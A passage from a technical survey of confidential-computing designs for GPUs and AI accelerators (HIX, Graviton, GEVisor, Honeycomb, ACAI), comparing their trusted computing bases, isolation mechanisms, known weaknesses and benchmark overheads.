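| Needleman-Wunsch | 192.1 | 439 | 747 | +70% |
| Back Propagation | 159.8 | 325 | 590 | +82% |
| Gaussian Elimination | 64.0 | 2,466 | 2,420 | −2% |
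| Breadth-First Search | 49.6 | 209 | 270 | +29% |
| SRAD | 48.4 | 780 | 952 | +22% |
| LU Decomposition | 32.0 | 272 | 219 | −19% |
| Hotspot | 12.0 | 212 | 108 | −49% |
| K-nearest Neighbors | 0.5 | 179 | 97 | −46% |

The average slowdown was 26.8%, but results varied widely. Four programs ran faster under HIX. Jang and colleagues attribute the gains in three of them to quicker startup, which is unrelated to the overhead of protection. The five programs that slowed down took 71% longer on average.

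For AI, the slowdown would depend on how often data crosses the bus. A server that loads a model's weights once and then receives short prompts resembles the multiplication test, while training a small network on a constant stream of images is closer to the addition test. Back Propagation, a test based on the method used to train neural networks, took 82% longer.

Sharing the GPU made HIX slower still. The Rodinia programs took 45.2% longer on HIX than on Gdev with two simultaneous users, and 39.7% longer with four. HIX gives each user a separate GPU context and key, but the GPU tested could run only one context at a time. Encryption and decryption on the GPU added more context switches. Jang and colleagues expected newer GPUs, which can run several isolated contexts together, to reduce this overhead, but they did not test one.

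### What emulation can reveal

The encryption, the copying and the GPU's computations were all real, so the overhead per megabyte is a valid measurement for that hardware. The prototype shows that a GPU driver can work inside an enclave and offer applications almost the same functions as CUDA. However, the driver was Gdev, and NVIDIA's own driver might be harder to move into one.

Emulation cannot show how long the four checks would take in a real CPU, how much chip area they would need, or whether they would slow down other memory accesses. A VM exit takes much longer than a comparison in hardware, so the prototype probably overstates how long the checks would take. It is also weak evidence of how secure a finished chip would be. QEMU's root port has only the registers its programmers gave it, whereas the BREAKFAST attack on AMD's processors used address settings inside the chip.

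The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) warns against comparing the overheads of different designs, because researchers measured them under different conditions and on different platforms, such as HIX's emulated system.

### What HIX leaves unprotected

HIX does not defend against physical attacks. Data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted, and an attacker with special hardware could inject commands into the PCI Express bus. Those commands would bypass the CPU's address translation, so the four checks would not apply to them.

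HIX also lacks demand paging, in which a GPU fetches data from main memory when a program needs it, so all of a program's data must be in the GPU's memory before the program starts. A model too large for one GPU would have to be divided among several, but HIX does not support peer-to-peer transfers between them. In *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2022) point out that isolation on one computer's bus does not cover data-centre accelerators in separate nodes and racks.

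The driver remains in the TCB. Moving it into an enclave protects it from the operating system but does not remove its bugs. Wu and colleagues put its size at 39,000 to 2 million lines of code. The GPU enclave also handles every user's requests and keys, so one exploitable bug could expose all of them.

Side channels are also outside HIX's scope. Protecting the contents of commands and data does not hide when they are sent, and *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that the operating system can learn about encrypted images by timing the programs a GPU runs on them. The attack used only these times to tell which of two classes an image belonged to, and was right 78% of the time.

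### Graviton: changing the GPU

Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, took the opposite approach and changed the GPU but not the CPU. Their design leaves the driver in the operating system and takes away its direct access to sensitive GPU memory. It divides that memory into three regions:

- **Unprotected:** The CPU can read and write this region by MMIO. The driver uses it for harmless items such as synchronization buffers.
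- **Protected:** The driver decides where to put things in this region, but only the GPU can read or write them. It holds applications' code and data, and the GPU's page tables.
- **Hidden:** Only the command processor, the part of the GPU that receives commands, can use this region. It holds encryption keys and a table of who owns each protected page.

The GPU's bus controller enforces the division by checking the address of each MMIO access. Untrusted software can choose the size of each region, but a bad choice can only prevent applications from using the GPU securely.

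The command processor also acts as a monitor for the GPU's page tables. The driver can no longer write to these tables itself and must request changes from the command processor. If a hostile driver tries to map a victim's page into a second context, the command processor looks up the page in its ownership table and rejects the request because the page belongs to another context. The ownership table has an 8-byte entry for each 4 KB page, so a GPU with 6 GB of memory needs about 12 MB for it.

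The driver cannot get around this by freeing the page first. To free a page, it needs an authentication code made with a key that only the application's runtime and the command processor hold. If the application crashes and cannot supply the code, the driver can still order the command processor to destroy the whole context. The command processor then erases the pages before anyone else can use them. A hostile driver can therefore stop a job but cannot read its data, and the GPU remains usable without the restart that HIX requires.

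In Graviton, each GPU has a secret key from the factory and uses it to prove its identity. The application's runtime, in a CPU enclave, checks this proof and then encrypts both its commands and its data. The encryption protects against someone who probes the PCI Express bus, an attack HIX does not try to prevent. Graviton still trusts the GPU's own memory, because in the GPUs it targets, the memory is in the same package as the processor and very hard to tap.

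Graviton also avoids the circular problem of delivering a decryption program. The runtime sends the program unencrypted, has the command processor measure the memory that holds it, and sends a data key only if the measurement is correct.

The two designs remove different things from the TCB:

| | HIX | Graviton |
|---|---|---|
| Modified hardware | CPU and root complex | GPU |
| Operating system | Untrusted | Untrusted |
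| GPU driver | Trusted, in the GPU enclave | Untrusted, in the operating system |
| PCI Express routing | Trusted after the freeze | Untrusted |
| GPU firmware | Trusted after measurement | Trusted, and enforces the isolation |

Graviton removes more software from the TCB on the CPU side, but its security depends on new functions in the GPU. Wu and colleagues list the GPU's firmware as Graviton's software TCB but don't give its size, so their comparison does not show which design has less code to trust.

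Graviton's evaluation also relied on emulation. Volos and colleagues used real NVIDIA GPUs, but software on the host computer carried out the new commands. The application and runtime did not yet run in an SGX enclave, so the results exclude that overhead. With a small image-recognition network, training took 53% longer and testing the trained network took 57% longer. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting and checking commands, because the network runs many short programs on the GPU. HIX avoids this overhead by controlling access to the command buffer.

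The paper's main overhead figure is 17% to 33%. The 17% is for the same network and assumes a hardware decryption engine that the GPU did not have. Copying data was slow in Graviton too, with a secure transfer of 64 MB taking 177 milliseconds instead of 11.

Nobody had built or deployed either design by 2020, according to Hunt and colleagues. Protection inside the accelerator later reached real chips. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* cites the Graviton paper as part of its plan for confidential GPUs, and describes a protected memory region in NVIDIA's A100 that the host cannot access through MMIO. NVIDIA's later H100 encrypts traffic between itself and the CPU, as *EnclaveX* (2026) notes. Two of Graviton's designers also worked on a version for a Graphcore AI chip. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues,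 2023) reports that the additions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5%.

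## A working prototype: GEVisor's region tables and extended page tables

Jang and colleagues used a hypervisor to imitate a processor that had not been built, whereas GEVisor's hypervisor provides the protection itself, so the design works with an unmodified CPU and GPU. Wu and colleagues built GEVisor from Bareflank, an open-source kit for making hypervisors. GEVisor has about 3,800 lines of code.

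The application runs in an SGX enclave with a modified GPU runtime. A small part of the runtime stays outside the enclave, where it uses the operating system's driver to create a GPU context and map the DMA and command buffers. The part inside the enclave copies data and commands to and from these buffers. Nothing in the buffers is encrypted, so GEVisor has to keep all other software out of them.

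### Launching beneath a running operating system

Most hypervisors start before the operating system. GEVisor starts after it, using Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, which provides the dynamic root of trust. The launch takes four steps:

1. The user loads three programs into memory: a startup module called SINIT, a loader called TBoot, and GEVisor.
2. TBoot runs the SENTER instruction, which makes the CPU measure SINIT.
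3. SINIT checks the CPU, chipset and BIOS, then measures TBoot.
4. TBoot measures GEVisor and starts it.

TBoot runs in step 2 before anything has measured it, but this is harmless because if an attacker has altered TBoot, its measurement in step 3 won't match the expected value.

TBoot normally works only while a machine starts up, with the help of a boot loader. Wu and colleagues removed the part that depends on the boot loader and wrote code that copies TBoot to the right place in memory on a running machine.

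After the launch, the operating system continues as GEVisor's guest. GEVisor's EPT maps each guest-physical address to an identical host-physical address. It restricts access only to the GPU buffers, the enclave's pages and the pages the enclave uses to communicate with GEVisor. Other programs can use the rest of memory without causing EPT violations. GEVisor also reserves a few CPU cores for itself, which is a noticeable loss on the six-core test machine.

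### Joining the TPM and SGX

A remote user has to check both the hypervisor, which the TPM measures, and the enclave, which SGX measures. Wu and colleagues combine these checks in a scheme they call linear remote attestation. The TPM creates two attestation keys. The first signs the hypervisor's measurement, and the second is the basis for the enclave's key. The first key also certifies the enclave's key, so no outside certificate authority is needed. A user who receives a signed statement from the enclave can follow the enclave's certificate back to the TPM, and from there to the hypervisor's measurement.

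The TPM took 197 milliseconds to sign a statement and SGX took 11. This delay hardly matters if the user checks the machine once at the start of a session.

The certificate proves that a TPM approved the enclave's key, but not that the TPM and the enclave are in the same computer. This allows the cuckoo attack that Weiser and Werner described, in which an attacker forwards the enclave's requests to a TPM in another computer. Wu and colleagues do not discuss the attack or describe a defence.

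### A channel between enclave and hypervisor

Software normally calls a hypervisor with the VMCALL instruction. According to Intel's processor manual, VMCALL causes an error inside an enclave instead of reaching the hypervisor. GEVisor therefore communicates with the enclave through shared memory. The enclave's host process, the ordinary program that contains the enclave, maps a region at an agreed address such as 0x100000, and GEVisor protects that region with extended page tables (EPT).

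The enclave writes 64-byte messages into this region. A message might contain the virtual address and size of a buffer, or the number of a new GPU context.

GEVisor has to let the enclave use the channel but keep the host process out. Hypervisors can usually distinguish processes by CR3, the CPU register that holds the location of the current page table, but an enclave and its host process share a page table. GEVisor instead opens the channel only while the enclave is running, so it has to know when the enclave starts and stops.

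### Filling the MRtable

GEVisor's memory-region table, the MRtable, has four columns: enclave ID, virtual address, physical address and size. When the enclave starts, its runtime sends GEVisor the virtual addresses and sizes of its buffers. GEVisor finds the physical addresses by reading the process's page table itself (a "software page walk") rather than getting them from the operating system. It stores the results in memory it has reserved.

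The operating system still writes the page table, so it can choose which pages GEVisor finds. This often does no harm, because GEVisor protects whichever pages those are. But if an attacker starts a second enclave and the operating system maps that enclave's buffer to a page that already belongs to the victim, GEVisor would have to detect the overlap and reject the new entry. Graviton's command processor makes a similar check for GPU memory, but Wu and colleagues do not describe one for the MRtable.

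### One access permitted and one refused

Suppose two enclaves have registered these regions. GEVisor keeps a separate table for each enclave, but the entries appear together here:

| Enclave | Virtual address | Physical address | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x00200000 | 0x8E020000 | 4 KB | Commands |
| 1 | 0x00400000 | 0x12200000 | 2 MB | Data |
| 2 | 0x00400000 | 0x15600000 | 2 MB | Data |

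GEVisor can control access in two ways, by EPT trapping or by asynchronous hypercalls. With EPT trapping, it removes the read and write permissions for every page in the table. Any access to one of these pages then causes a VM exit, and GEVisor makes three checks:

1. The current process has an enclave in the MRtable.
2. The virtual address matches the one in the table.
3. The physical address matches the one in the table.

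Enclave 1 now writes a number from its matrix to virtual address 0x00401A38. The page table translates this address to physical address 0x12201A38, and the missing permission causes a VM exit. The attacker controls enclave 2 in another process. The operating system maps enclave 1's page into that process at virtual address 0x00401000, and the process tries to read it.

| Check | Enclave 1 writes to its own buffer | Enclave 2's process reads enclave 1's buffer |
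|---|---|---|
| Process has an enclave | Yes, enclave 1 | Yes, enclave 2 |
| Virtual address matches | Yes, it is in enclave 1's data region | Yes, it is in enclave 2's data region |
| Physical address matches | Yes | No, the table gives page 0x15601000 but the access is to 0x12201000 |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

A process without an enclave would fail the first check. When GEVisor refuses an access, it sends the operating system a general protection fault, an error that normally causes the operating system to terminate the offending process. A hostile operating system might ignore the fault, but the read would already have failed.

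These checks happen only after a trap, so they do not stop the page-table redirection that HIX prevents. The operating system could change enclave 1's page table so that 0x00401000 maps to an ordinary page at 0x12800000. That page is not in the MRtable, so its EPT permissions are still in place. Enclave 1 would write its matrix there without causing a trap, and the operating system could read it. GEVisor could restrict changes to the page tables, but Wu and colleagues do not include page tables in the memory it protects.

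### When the enclave stops running

EPT permissions apply to a whole CPU core, regardless of which program is running on it. GEVisor therefore opens the buffers only on the core that is running the enclave, and has to close them again when the enclave stops. The three checks alone would not stop the operating system from reading the buffer at its registered virtual address while the enclave's process was still the current one.

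An enclave can stop for three reasons. It may call code outside itself, for example to make a system call. An interrupt or error may force the CPU out of it, which is called an asynchronous exit. Or the enclave may end.

GEVisor can trap the privileged instructions that create and remove enclaves, and slides from the KVM Forum (2018) list the CPU's controls for this. In their section on implementation, Wu and colleagues write that it cannot trap the instructions that enter and leave an enclave, because they are unprivileged. They instead added code to the runtime, which sends GEVisor a message before each outside call and after each entry. In their description of the channel, they write that GEVisor does trap entries and exits, but the implementation section describes what they built.

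The runtime cannot send a message before an interrupt. Wu and colleagues write that GEVisor detects asynchronous exits and closes the buffers, but they do not explain how. A hypervisor could detect an exit caused by an interrupt by making interrupts cause VM exits and checking bit 27 of the exit reason, which is set, according to Intel's manual, when the CPU was inside an enclave. The same bit could help GEVisor distinguish an enclave from its host process, though it does not identify which enclave was running.

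Returning to the enclave is harder to secure. After an asynchronous exit, code in the host process runs the ERESUME instruction, and the enclave continues from where it stopped. The enclave skips the runtime's entry code, so it sends no message. GEVisor could reopen the buffer when the enclave's next access to it traps.

However, every VM exit also forces the CPU out of the enclave. According to the Android KVM source code, the hypervisor then cannot identify the instruction that caused the exit, so it cannot practically carry out the access for the enclave. It has to restore the permission and let the enclave retry the access. But when the hypervisor returns control, the CPU continues in the untrusted host process, which is supposed to resume the enclave with ERESUME. A hostile host process could read the now-accessible buffer before doing so.

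This problem affects any access that GEVisor permits after an EPT trap, including the one in the example. If the buffer contained the GPU's result, the attacker could read or change it before the enclave read it. A hypervisor might prevent this by restricting which code can run before ERESUME. Wu and colleagues do not mention the problem.

When an enclave ends, even because its program crashed, GEVisor makes sure that the runtime erases both buffers before the operating system can reuse them. Wu and colleagues do not explain how a crashed program's runtime could erase the buffers, though GEVisor could do so instead.

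### Other devices and GPU contexts

GEVisor sets up the IOMMU so that a malicious device cannot use DMA to reach the GPU's buffers. To counter the MMIO mapping attack, it traps the instructions that read and write I/O ports and checks PCI configuration space and the base address registers. It sets these traps with the bitmap that Zhou and colleagues also used.

Wu and colleagues do not mention the memory-mapped window into configuration space, which software can use without those instructions. If GEVisor leaves the window unprotected, the operating system can still move a network card to the GPU's addresses. Zhou and colleagues' fix, which protects the window with EPT, would probably need little code.

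A second table, the ownership metadata table, keeps GPU contexts apart. It has the MRtable's columns plus one for the context ID. One row might record that context 0 of enclave 1 owns 2 MB starting at virtual address 0x600000. The runtime reports each new context, and GEVisor again finds the physical addresses itself.

The method depends on Unified Memory, an NVIDIA software feature that lets the CPU and GPU use the same virtual addresses. Wu and colleagues write that each context then corresponds to different physical pages in host memory, which GEVisor can protect with extended page tables. If the driver tries to access a page belonging to an enclave's context, GEVisor traps the access and looks up the owner.

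This stops the driver from reading those pages with the CPU, but EPT does not check what the GPU reads in its own memory. To stop a hostile driver from mapping a victim's page into a second context, GEVisor would have to inspect the driver's changes to the GPU's page tables, as Graviton's command processor does. The ownership table lists the data belonging to each context, but Wu and colleagues do not say whether it also covers the page tables. Their case for isolating contexts is therefore weaker than their case for protecting the buffers.

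### Page size and the number of traps

EPT trapping is slow when a program moves a lot of data. Each trapped access takes four switches: out of the enclave, out to the hypervisor, back to the guest, and back into the enclave.

The Back Propagation program from the Rodinia benchmarks moves 117 MB of data, or 29,952 pages of 4 KB each. If each page caused one trap, the CPU would make 119,808 switches, four per page. With 2 MB pages, the data would fill 59 pages and need only 236 switches, so Wu and colleagues added support for them. But GEVisor can then open or close memory only in 2 MB blocks, so each buffer needs a large block to itself.

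### Asynchronous hypercalls

The other method avoids trapping the enclave's own accesses. The runtime announces them to GEVisor in messages called asynchronous hypercalls:

1. The enclave writes a batch of messages into a free slot in the shared memory and marks the slot as busy.
2. The enclave continues working without waiting for an answer.
3. One of GEVisor's reserved cores compares each announced access with the MRtable.
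4. GEVisor marks the slot as free.

Waking another core takes time, so this method is worthwhile only for large batches. In the paper's test, asynchronous calls became faster than ordinary ones at 23 messages per batch when a different core handled them, and at 10 when the same core did.

A hostile driver would not notify GEVisor before trying to read the enclave's buffer, so the system needs another way to block that access. Wu and colleagues do not make clear what it is. They write that enclaves can use hypercalls "instead of revoking" the EPT permissions for each DMA page. Taken literally, this would let the driver read the buffer without sending GEVisor a request that it could refuse.

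On a more favourable reading, GEVisor leaves the permissions in place only on the enclave's core, and only while the enclave is running. EPT would still block every other core, and hypercalls would replace only the traps caused by the enclave itself. This fits the researchers' general statement that only the enclave's core can access the buffers, and is probably what they intended, but they never state that the rule also applies with hypercalls. This matters because their main performance figures come from the hypercall method.

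Hypercalls do help GEVisor detect the redirected page table described earlier, but they may not prevent a leak. The runtime reports the virtual address it is using, and GEVisor can find the physical address and determine that it is not in the MRtable. But the enclave does not wait for this check, so it may already have written secret data to the wrong page.

### Performance

Wu and colleagues compared GEVisor with two systems that lack its protection. One was unmodified Gdev, which was also the baseline for HIX. The other, which they call Enclave-GPU, ran a modified Gdev runtime inside an SGX enclave without GEVisor.

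The team tested nine image-recognition networks with Darknet, an open-source program for running neural networks. The networks were already trained, so the test measured inference only. These are the times in seconds, with GEVisor using asynchronous hypercalls:

| Network | Gdev | Enclave-GPU | GEVisor | GEVisor compared with Gdev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16 | 22 | 25 | +56% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16 | 18 | +50% |
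| ResNet-101 | 15 | 20 | 21 | +40% |
| ResNet-152 | 20 | 30 | 33 | +65% |
| DenseNet-201 | 9 | 12 | 14 | +56% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 11 | 15 | 17 | +55% |
| ResNeXt-152 | 21 | 26 | 29 | +38% |
| VGG-conv | 14 | 23 | 25 | +79% |
| VGG-16 | 51 | 69 | 78 | +53% |
| Total | 169 | 233 | 260 | +54% |

Wu and colleagues report that GEVisor adds an average overhead of 13.1%. Their abstract describes this as a comparison with "native GPU computation", but the evaluation section compares GEVisor with Enclave-GPU, so the figure is the overhead for a program that already runs in an enclave. (The times in the table give 11.6%, a difference that could be due to rounding.) An unprotected program would take about 1.5 times as long once both the enclave and GEVisor were added. The enclave accounted for 64 of the 91 extra seconds and GEVisor for 27.

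Part of the enclave's overhead probably comes from a shortage of protected memory. The test machine had 128 MB for enclave pages, but the weights of VGG-16 take up about 550 MB. When this memory is full, the operating system has to move pages out. According to Intel's manual, it blocks the page, interrupts the cores running the enclave, and has the CPU encrypt the page before it goes into ordinary memory. A processor with more enclave memory would avoid much of this work.

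For the Rodinia programs, Wu and colleagues report an average overhead of 18%, again compared with Enclave-GPU. Asynchronous hypercalls were the fastest form of protection for most programs, but were slower for small ones such as K-nearest Neighbors, which moves only 334 KB and sends too few messages to make up for the time spent waking another core. For Gaussian Elimination, which spends most of its time computing, EPT trapping added less overhead than it did for programs that move a lot of data.

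In a separate Rodinia test, GEVisor took 67% longer on average than unprotected Gdev. This makes GEVisor compare less favourably with HIX than a table by Wu and colleagues suggests. The table lists overheads of 26% for HIX and 13.1% for GEVisor, but the HIX figure is relative to unprotected Gdev. The two teams also used different machines, so their results cannot establish which design is faster.

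The same test divided each program's data between two enclaves that shared the GPU. The two enclaves took about 52% longer than two unprotected programs when each pair ran in parallel. The researchers attribute most of the slowdown to the isolation of GPU contexts, because the GPU switched often between the two contexts.

### The cost of copying results back

To find out where the time went, Wu and colleagues timed each stage of a matrix multiplication. The program copied 4 MB to the GPU and 4 MB back:

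| Stage | Enclave-GPU (ms) | GEVisor (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Start the GPU context | 171 | 180 |
| Copy data to the GPU | 5 | 10 |
| Multiply | 301 | 301 |
| Copy the result back | 30 | 60 |
| Close the context | 2 | 2 |

The GPU's computation was no slower, but copying data to the GPU and copying it back each took twice as long. Copying back accounted for 30 of the 44 extra milliseconds, and the researchers attribute this to monitoring the GPU's pages for context isolation.

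GEVisor's two copies added 35 milliseconds for 8 MB, or about 4.4 milliseconds per megabyte. HIX, which encrypts its data, added about 1.9. The comparison is rough because the HIX figure comes from much larger transfers, which would spread any fixed delay over more data. Wu and colleagues left data unencrypted to save time, but this test does not show that doing so made transfers faster.

As with HIX, the overhead should be small for AI inference that keeps a model's weights on the GPU and returns short answers. A model too large for the GPU's memory would run more slowly, because the server would have to keep moving weights or intermediate results across the bus.

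### Old hardware and an open-source runtime

It is unclear which GPU Wu and colleagues tested. They name an NVIDIA Pascal GPU in the abstract but a GeForce GTX TITAN Black, which is two generations older, in the evaluation section. Wu's code page lists the TITAN Black and an even older GT 420, but no Pascal GPU, so the measurements probably come from the TITAN Black.

That GPU has 6 GB of memory, but a language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. GEVisor supports only one GPU, so such a model could not be split across several. Wu and colleagues propose adding a GPU number to the MRtable and expect this to take only a few extra milliseconds, but they did not test it. The change would also not protect the peer-to-peer transfers that large-scale training uses.

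Another obstacle is that GEVisor needs changes to the GPU runtime, which has to report buffers, contexts, entries and exits. Wu and colleagues could change Gdev because it is open source, but NVIDIA would probably have to change its closed-source CUDA runtime itself. GEVisor does not need the GPU driver's source code, which is one of its main advantages over designs that move the driver. But because it needs a modified runtime, Wu and colleagues' objection to moving proprietary drivers applies in part to their own design.

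### A proposal for confidential virtual machines

GEVisor also depends on SGX. According to *EnclaveX*, SGX's adoption has suffered because it is difficult to develop for, has limited software compatibility and is slow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that confidential virtual machines are becoming more popular than enclaves in the cloud, and write that GEVisor could be extended to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

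They tested this with ordinary virtual machines on KVM but give no measurements. They recommend assigning the whole GPU to one virtual machine and keeping guest-physical and host-physical addresses identical, which reduces the overhead of running one hypervisor on top of another. If all of a machine's virtual CPUs share one EPT, giving one of them access to a buffer would give all of them access. GEVisor would then have to record the virtual CPU in the MRtable and clear cached translations on the core concerned.

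Supporting a confidential virtual machine would require larger changes. If GEVisor ran as the host's hypervisor, it could not read the guest's page tables, so it could not walk them to fill the MRtable. It would have to run inside the guest or become part of the trusted layer beneath it, and Wu and colleagues do not say which they intend.

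## Prototypes for confidential virtual machines

The host's hypervisor cannot keep the region table for a confidential virtual machine, because the hypervisor is an adversary and could rewrite the table. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, also lists the host's administrators and I/O devices as adversaries. Another component must record who owns each piece of device memory.

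Processors already keep a record of this kind for main memory. AMD's SEV-SNP has a reverse map table, which records the owner of every physical page. Arm's CCA has a granule protection table, which assigns every page to one of four "worlds" with different privileges. Neither table covers a GPU's own memory. By default, the processor's memory protection also blocks the user's own GPU from the virtual machine's private memory, so the two have to exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer in unprotected memory. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2024), in *ACAI*, count three copies and two rounds of software encryption or decryption for each such transfer. Direct access to private memory would require only one copy and no software encryption.

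Researchers have tried keeping the missing record in a monitor inside a virtual machine, in the processor's most privileged firmware, and in a checking unit on the memory bus.

### Honeycomb's two monitors

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, run the application and the GPU driver in separate virtual machines, with a small monitor in each.

The application's virtual machine uses SEV-SNP, which provides several privilege levels inside one protected machine. The monitor, a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), runs at the highest level, above Linux and the application. All the application's requests to the GPU go through the SVSM, which encrypts outgoing data, controls the command queues, and launches only GPU programs that have passed a security check.

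The driver runs in a "sandbox" virtual machine on top of a small hypervisor that Mai and colleagues call the security monitor. AMD's driver changes the GPU's page tables through MMIO, and the security monitor intercepts these writes. The monitor keeps a table of the owner of each page of GPU memory, as Graviton's command processor does. If a hostile driver tries to map one application's private page into another's address space, the monitor looks up the page's owner and blocks the mapping.

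The security monitor must also check that the driver starts the GPU correctly. Mai and colleagues found no public specification for their GPU, an AMD RX 6900 XT, so they recorded a normal startup, studied the driver's source code, and built a model of the permitted steps. In the process they found five security bugs in the driver, two of which made it enable a command queue before finishing the queue's setup. The driver's developers confirmed all five, and Linux has included the fixes since version 5.19. Still, a model based on observation could permit a harmful step that only AMD's engineers would recognize.

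### Checking a GPU program before it runs

Honeycomb also restricts what GPU programs can do. When an application loads one, a validator analyses its machine code and accepts it only if every memory access stays in a permitted region. Because the validator checks the machine code, users do not have to trust the compiler.

Each application's address space on the GPU has four regions:

| Region | Contents | Access for the application's GPU programs |
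|---|---|---|
| Protected | Honeycomb's own records and outgoing messages | None |
| Read-only | Program code, arguments and incoming messages | Read |
| Read-write | Register values that a program has temporarily moved to memory | Saving and restoring registers, but no ordinary writes |
| Private | The application's data | Read and write |

Mai and colleagues give the example of a program that fills an array with one value. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number. Thread *t* of block *b* writes to this address:

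base + 4 × (256 × *b* + *t*)

Here, base is the array's starting address. Suppose the private region runs from address 0 to 0x40000000, with the other regions above it. The highest block number is 127 and the highest thread number is 255, so the last write is at base + 0x1FFFC. The program comes with a precondition that limits base to at most 0x3FFDFFFC. The address of the last write is therefore at most 0x3FFFFFF8, which is inside the private region, so the validator accepts the program.

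The validator does not have the real value of base, so the SVSM checks the precondition at every launch. If an attacker supplies 0x3FFF0000 as base, the last write would be at 0x4000FFFC, in another region, so the SVSM refuses to launch the program.

The program loads the number 256 from memory, since it is not in the machine code either. An attacker who could change it there would invalidate the whole calculation. The validator can treat it as a constant only because it is in the read-only region.

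This method works well for matrix multiplication, which accesses memory in a regular pattern. It fails for an access such as a[b[i]], where the address depends on stored data, so the developer has to add a runtime check. Mai and colleagues needed no checks for the language model BERT and 44 for NanoGPT, which trains small GPT models. Those 44 checks were in sorting programs that took less than 0.02% of the running time.

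Because every GPU program has to respect the regions, applications can exchange unencrypted data inside the GPU. A trusted function copies the data into a buffer that is in the sender's protected region and the receiver's read-only region. In a test with two applications that processed video in turn, each frame took 679 microseconds, compared with 18,579 microseconds when the frames were sent through an encrypted buffer in main memory.

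### Honeycomb's results and the path it assumes

Honeycomb's TCB has 82,738 lines of code, about one-eighteenth of the 1.5 million or so in Linux and its AMD driver. The Linux figure leaves out AMD's GPU libraries, which would add another 397,000 lines. But Honeycomb's figure omits the Linux kernel in the application's virtual machine, which could ordinarily read the application's memory.

The BERT test, which ran a trained model with 110 million weights, took 2% longer than on an unprotected system. The NanoGPT test, which trained a model with 124 million weights, took no longer. Both spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and Honeycomb uses the same GPU programs for this as the unprotected system. Across all 23 applications, Honeycomb ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower.

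The maximum speed of copying data from main memory to the GPU and back fell from 10.63 to 2.20 GB per second because a single CPU core did the encryption. Launching an empty GPU program took 25 microseconds instead of 13. An AI system that constantly moved weights to and from the GPU, or ran many very short GPU programs, would therefore slow down by more than 2%.

The design depends on an MMIO path to the GPU that the host cannot use or redirect. Mai and colleagues assume that one exists, for example through SEV-TIO, AMD's hardware support for trusted devices. Without such a path, a hostile host could write to the GPU directly and bypass the security monitor's ownership table.

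For servers without this hardware, they propose starting the server in the security monitor, which would set up the IOMMU and block direct transfers between devices before other software could interfere. The host's hypervisor would then run above the monitor. This is again effectively the measured-hypervisor model, and it adds the server's startup firmware to the TCB.

The prototype did not protect the sandbox virtual machine with SEV-SNP, because of complications in giving it direct access to the GPU. A hostile host could therefore have changed the security monitor's memory, including the ownership table. The tests are good evidence that checking GPU programs takes little time, but they do not demonstrate a working defence against the host.

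### ACAI: one mapping for the CPU and the device

ACAI extends Arm's confidential virtual machines, called realms, to accelerators. In Arm's design, the host's operating system and hypervisor run in the normal world, and realms run in the realm world. The monitor, trusted firmware in the root world, controls the granule protection table, which blocks the normal world from accessing realm memory. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), which is also trusted, isolates realms from one another with second-stage page tables, Arm's equivalent of the EPT.

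By default, the host's hypervisor controls the SMMU. This was harmless while devices could not access realm memory, but once a GPU has access, the SMMU's second-stage tables are as important to realm isolation as the RMM's.

Suppose a realm's matrix is at guest page 0x12345, which the RMM's table maps to host page 0x2B7C1. The GPU uses the same guest address for DMA, but the SMMU translates it with a separate table. If a hostile hypervisor changed the SMMU's entry to host page 0x2C000, the GPU would read whatever the attacker had put there. The application would not detect the change, because the CPU would still read the correct matrix at 0x12345.

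ACAI puts the SMMU's tables in memory that only the root world can access, so the hypervisor has to request any change through the monitor. To share a buffer with the GPU, the realm's operating system gives the RMM the buffer's guest addresses. The RMM finds the host addresses in its own table rather than getting them from the hypervisor, and the monitor copies the same pairs of guest and host addresses into the SMMU's table.

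Sridhara and colleagues organize the design around five invariants, rules that must always hold:

| Invariant | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|
| Each accelerator has an identity that no other device can forge. | A malicious device labels its requests with the GPU's identifier. It lacks the GPU's encryption key, so the processor discards them. |
| Each accelerator belongs to exactly one realm. | The hypervisor tries to attach the victim's GPU to an attacker's realm as well. The monitor finds it in its list and refuses. |
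| The CPU and the accelerator use the same mapping from guest pages to host pages. | The hypervisor redirects the GPU to a page with false input. |
| Only one guest page maps to each host page. | An attacker's realm asks to share a page that belongs to the victim. The RMM finds that the attacker does not own it. |
| Only one accelerator can reach each shared host page. | The hypervisor maps the victim's buffer for a device in another realm. The RMM finds the existing mapping and refuses. |

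The monitor also disables SMMU features that would bypass these rules, including one that lets devices mark their requests as already translated. *IOTLB-SC* describes this weakness.

ACAI needs no changes to Arm's CCA design, but it requires an accelerator with built-in protection and a PCI Express link that encrypts traffic. ACAI cannot separate users inside the GPU's memory, so it assigns each GPU to a single realm for the realm's entire lifetime.

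In ACAI, the driver runs inside the realm and is trusted, as is the realm's whole operating system. The TCB for a GPU is 26.1 million lines of code, of which ACAI adds only 3,704. ACAI is easy to adopt because applications and drivers can stay as they are, but a bug in the driver could still expose the user's data.

Processors with CCA were not available, so the researchers used Arm's official simulator. They linked it to a 2010 GPU, the GeForce GTX 460 SE, and to an FPGA, a chip that users can configure as a custom accelerator. Programs had an average overhead of 43.5% on the GPU and 12.1% on the FPGA, compared with an unprotected system. These figures are estimates because the simulator counts instructions rather than measuring time. The simulation also left out device attestation and the encryption of PCI Express traffic.

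Much of the GPU overhead came from sharing buffers one at a time. Back Propagation, which moved 71 MB, made about 9,300 requests to the RMM. Mapping all of a realm's memory for the GPU in advance made GPU programs 26% faster on average, but gave the GPU access to everything in the realm. Bounce buffers needed 26.8 times as many instructions as ACAI on average, mostly because the simulated CPU encrypted data in software.

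### StrongBox and CAGE: leaving the driver outside

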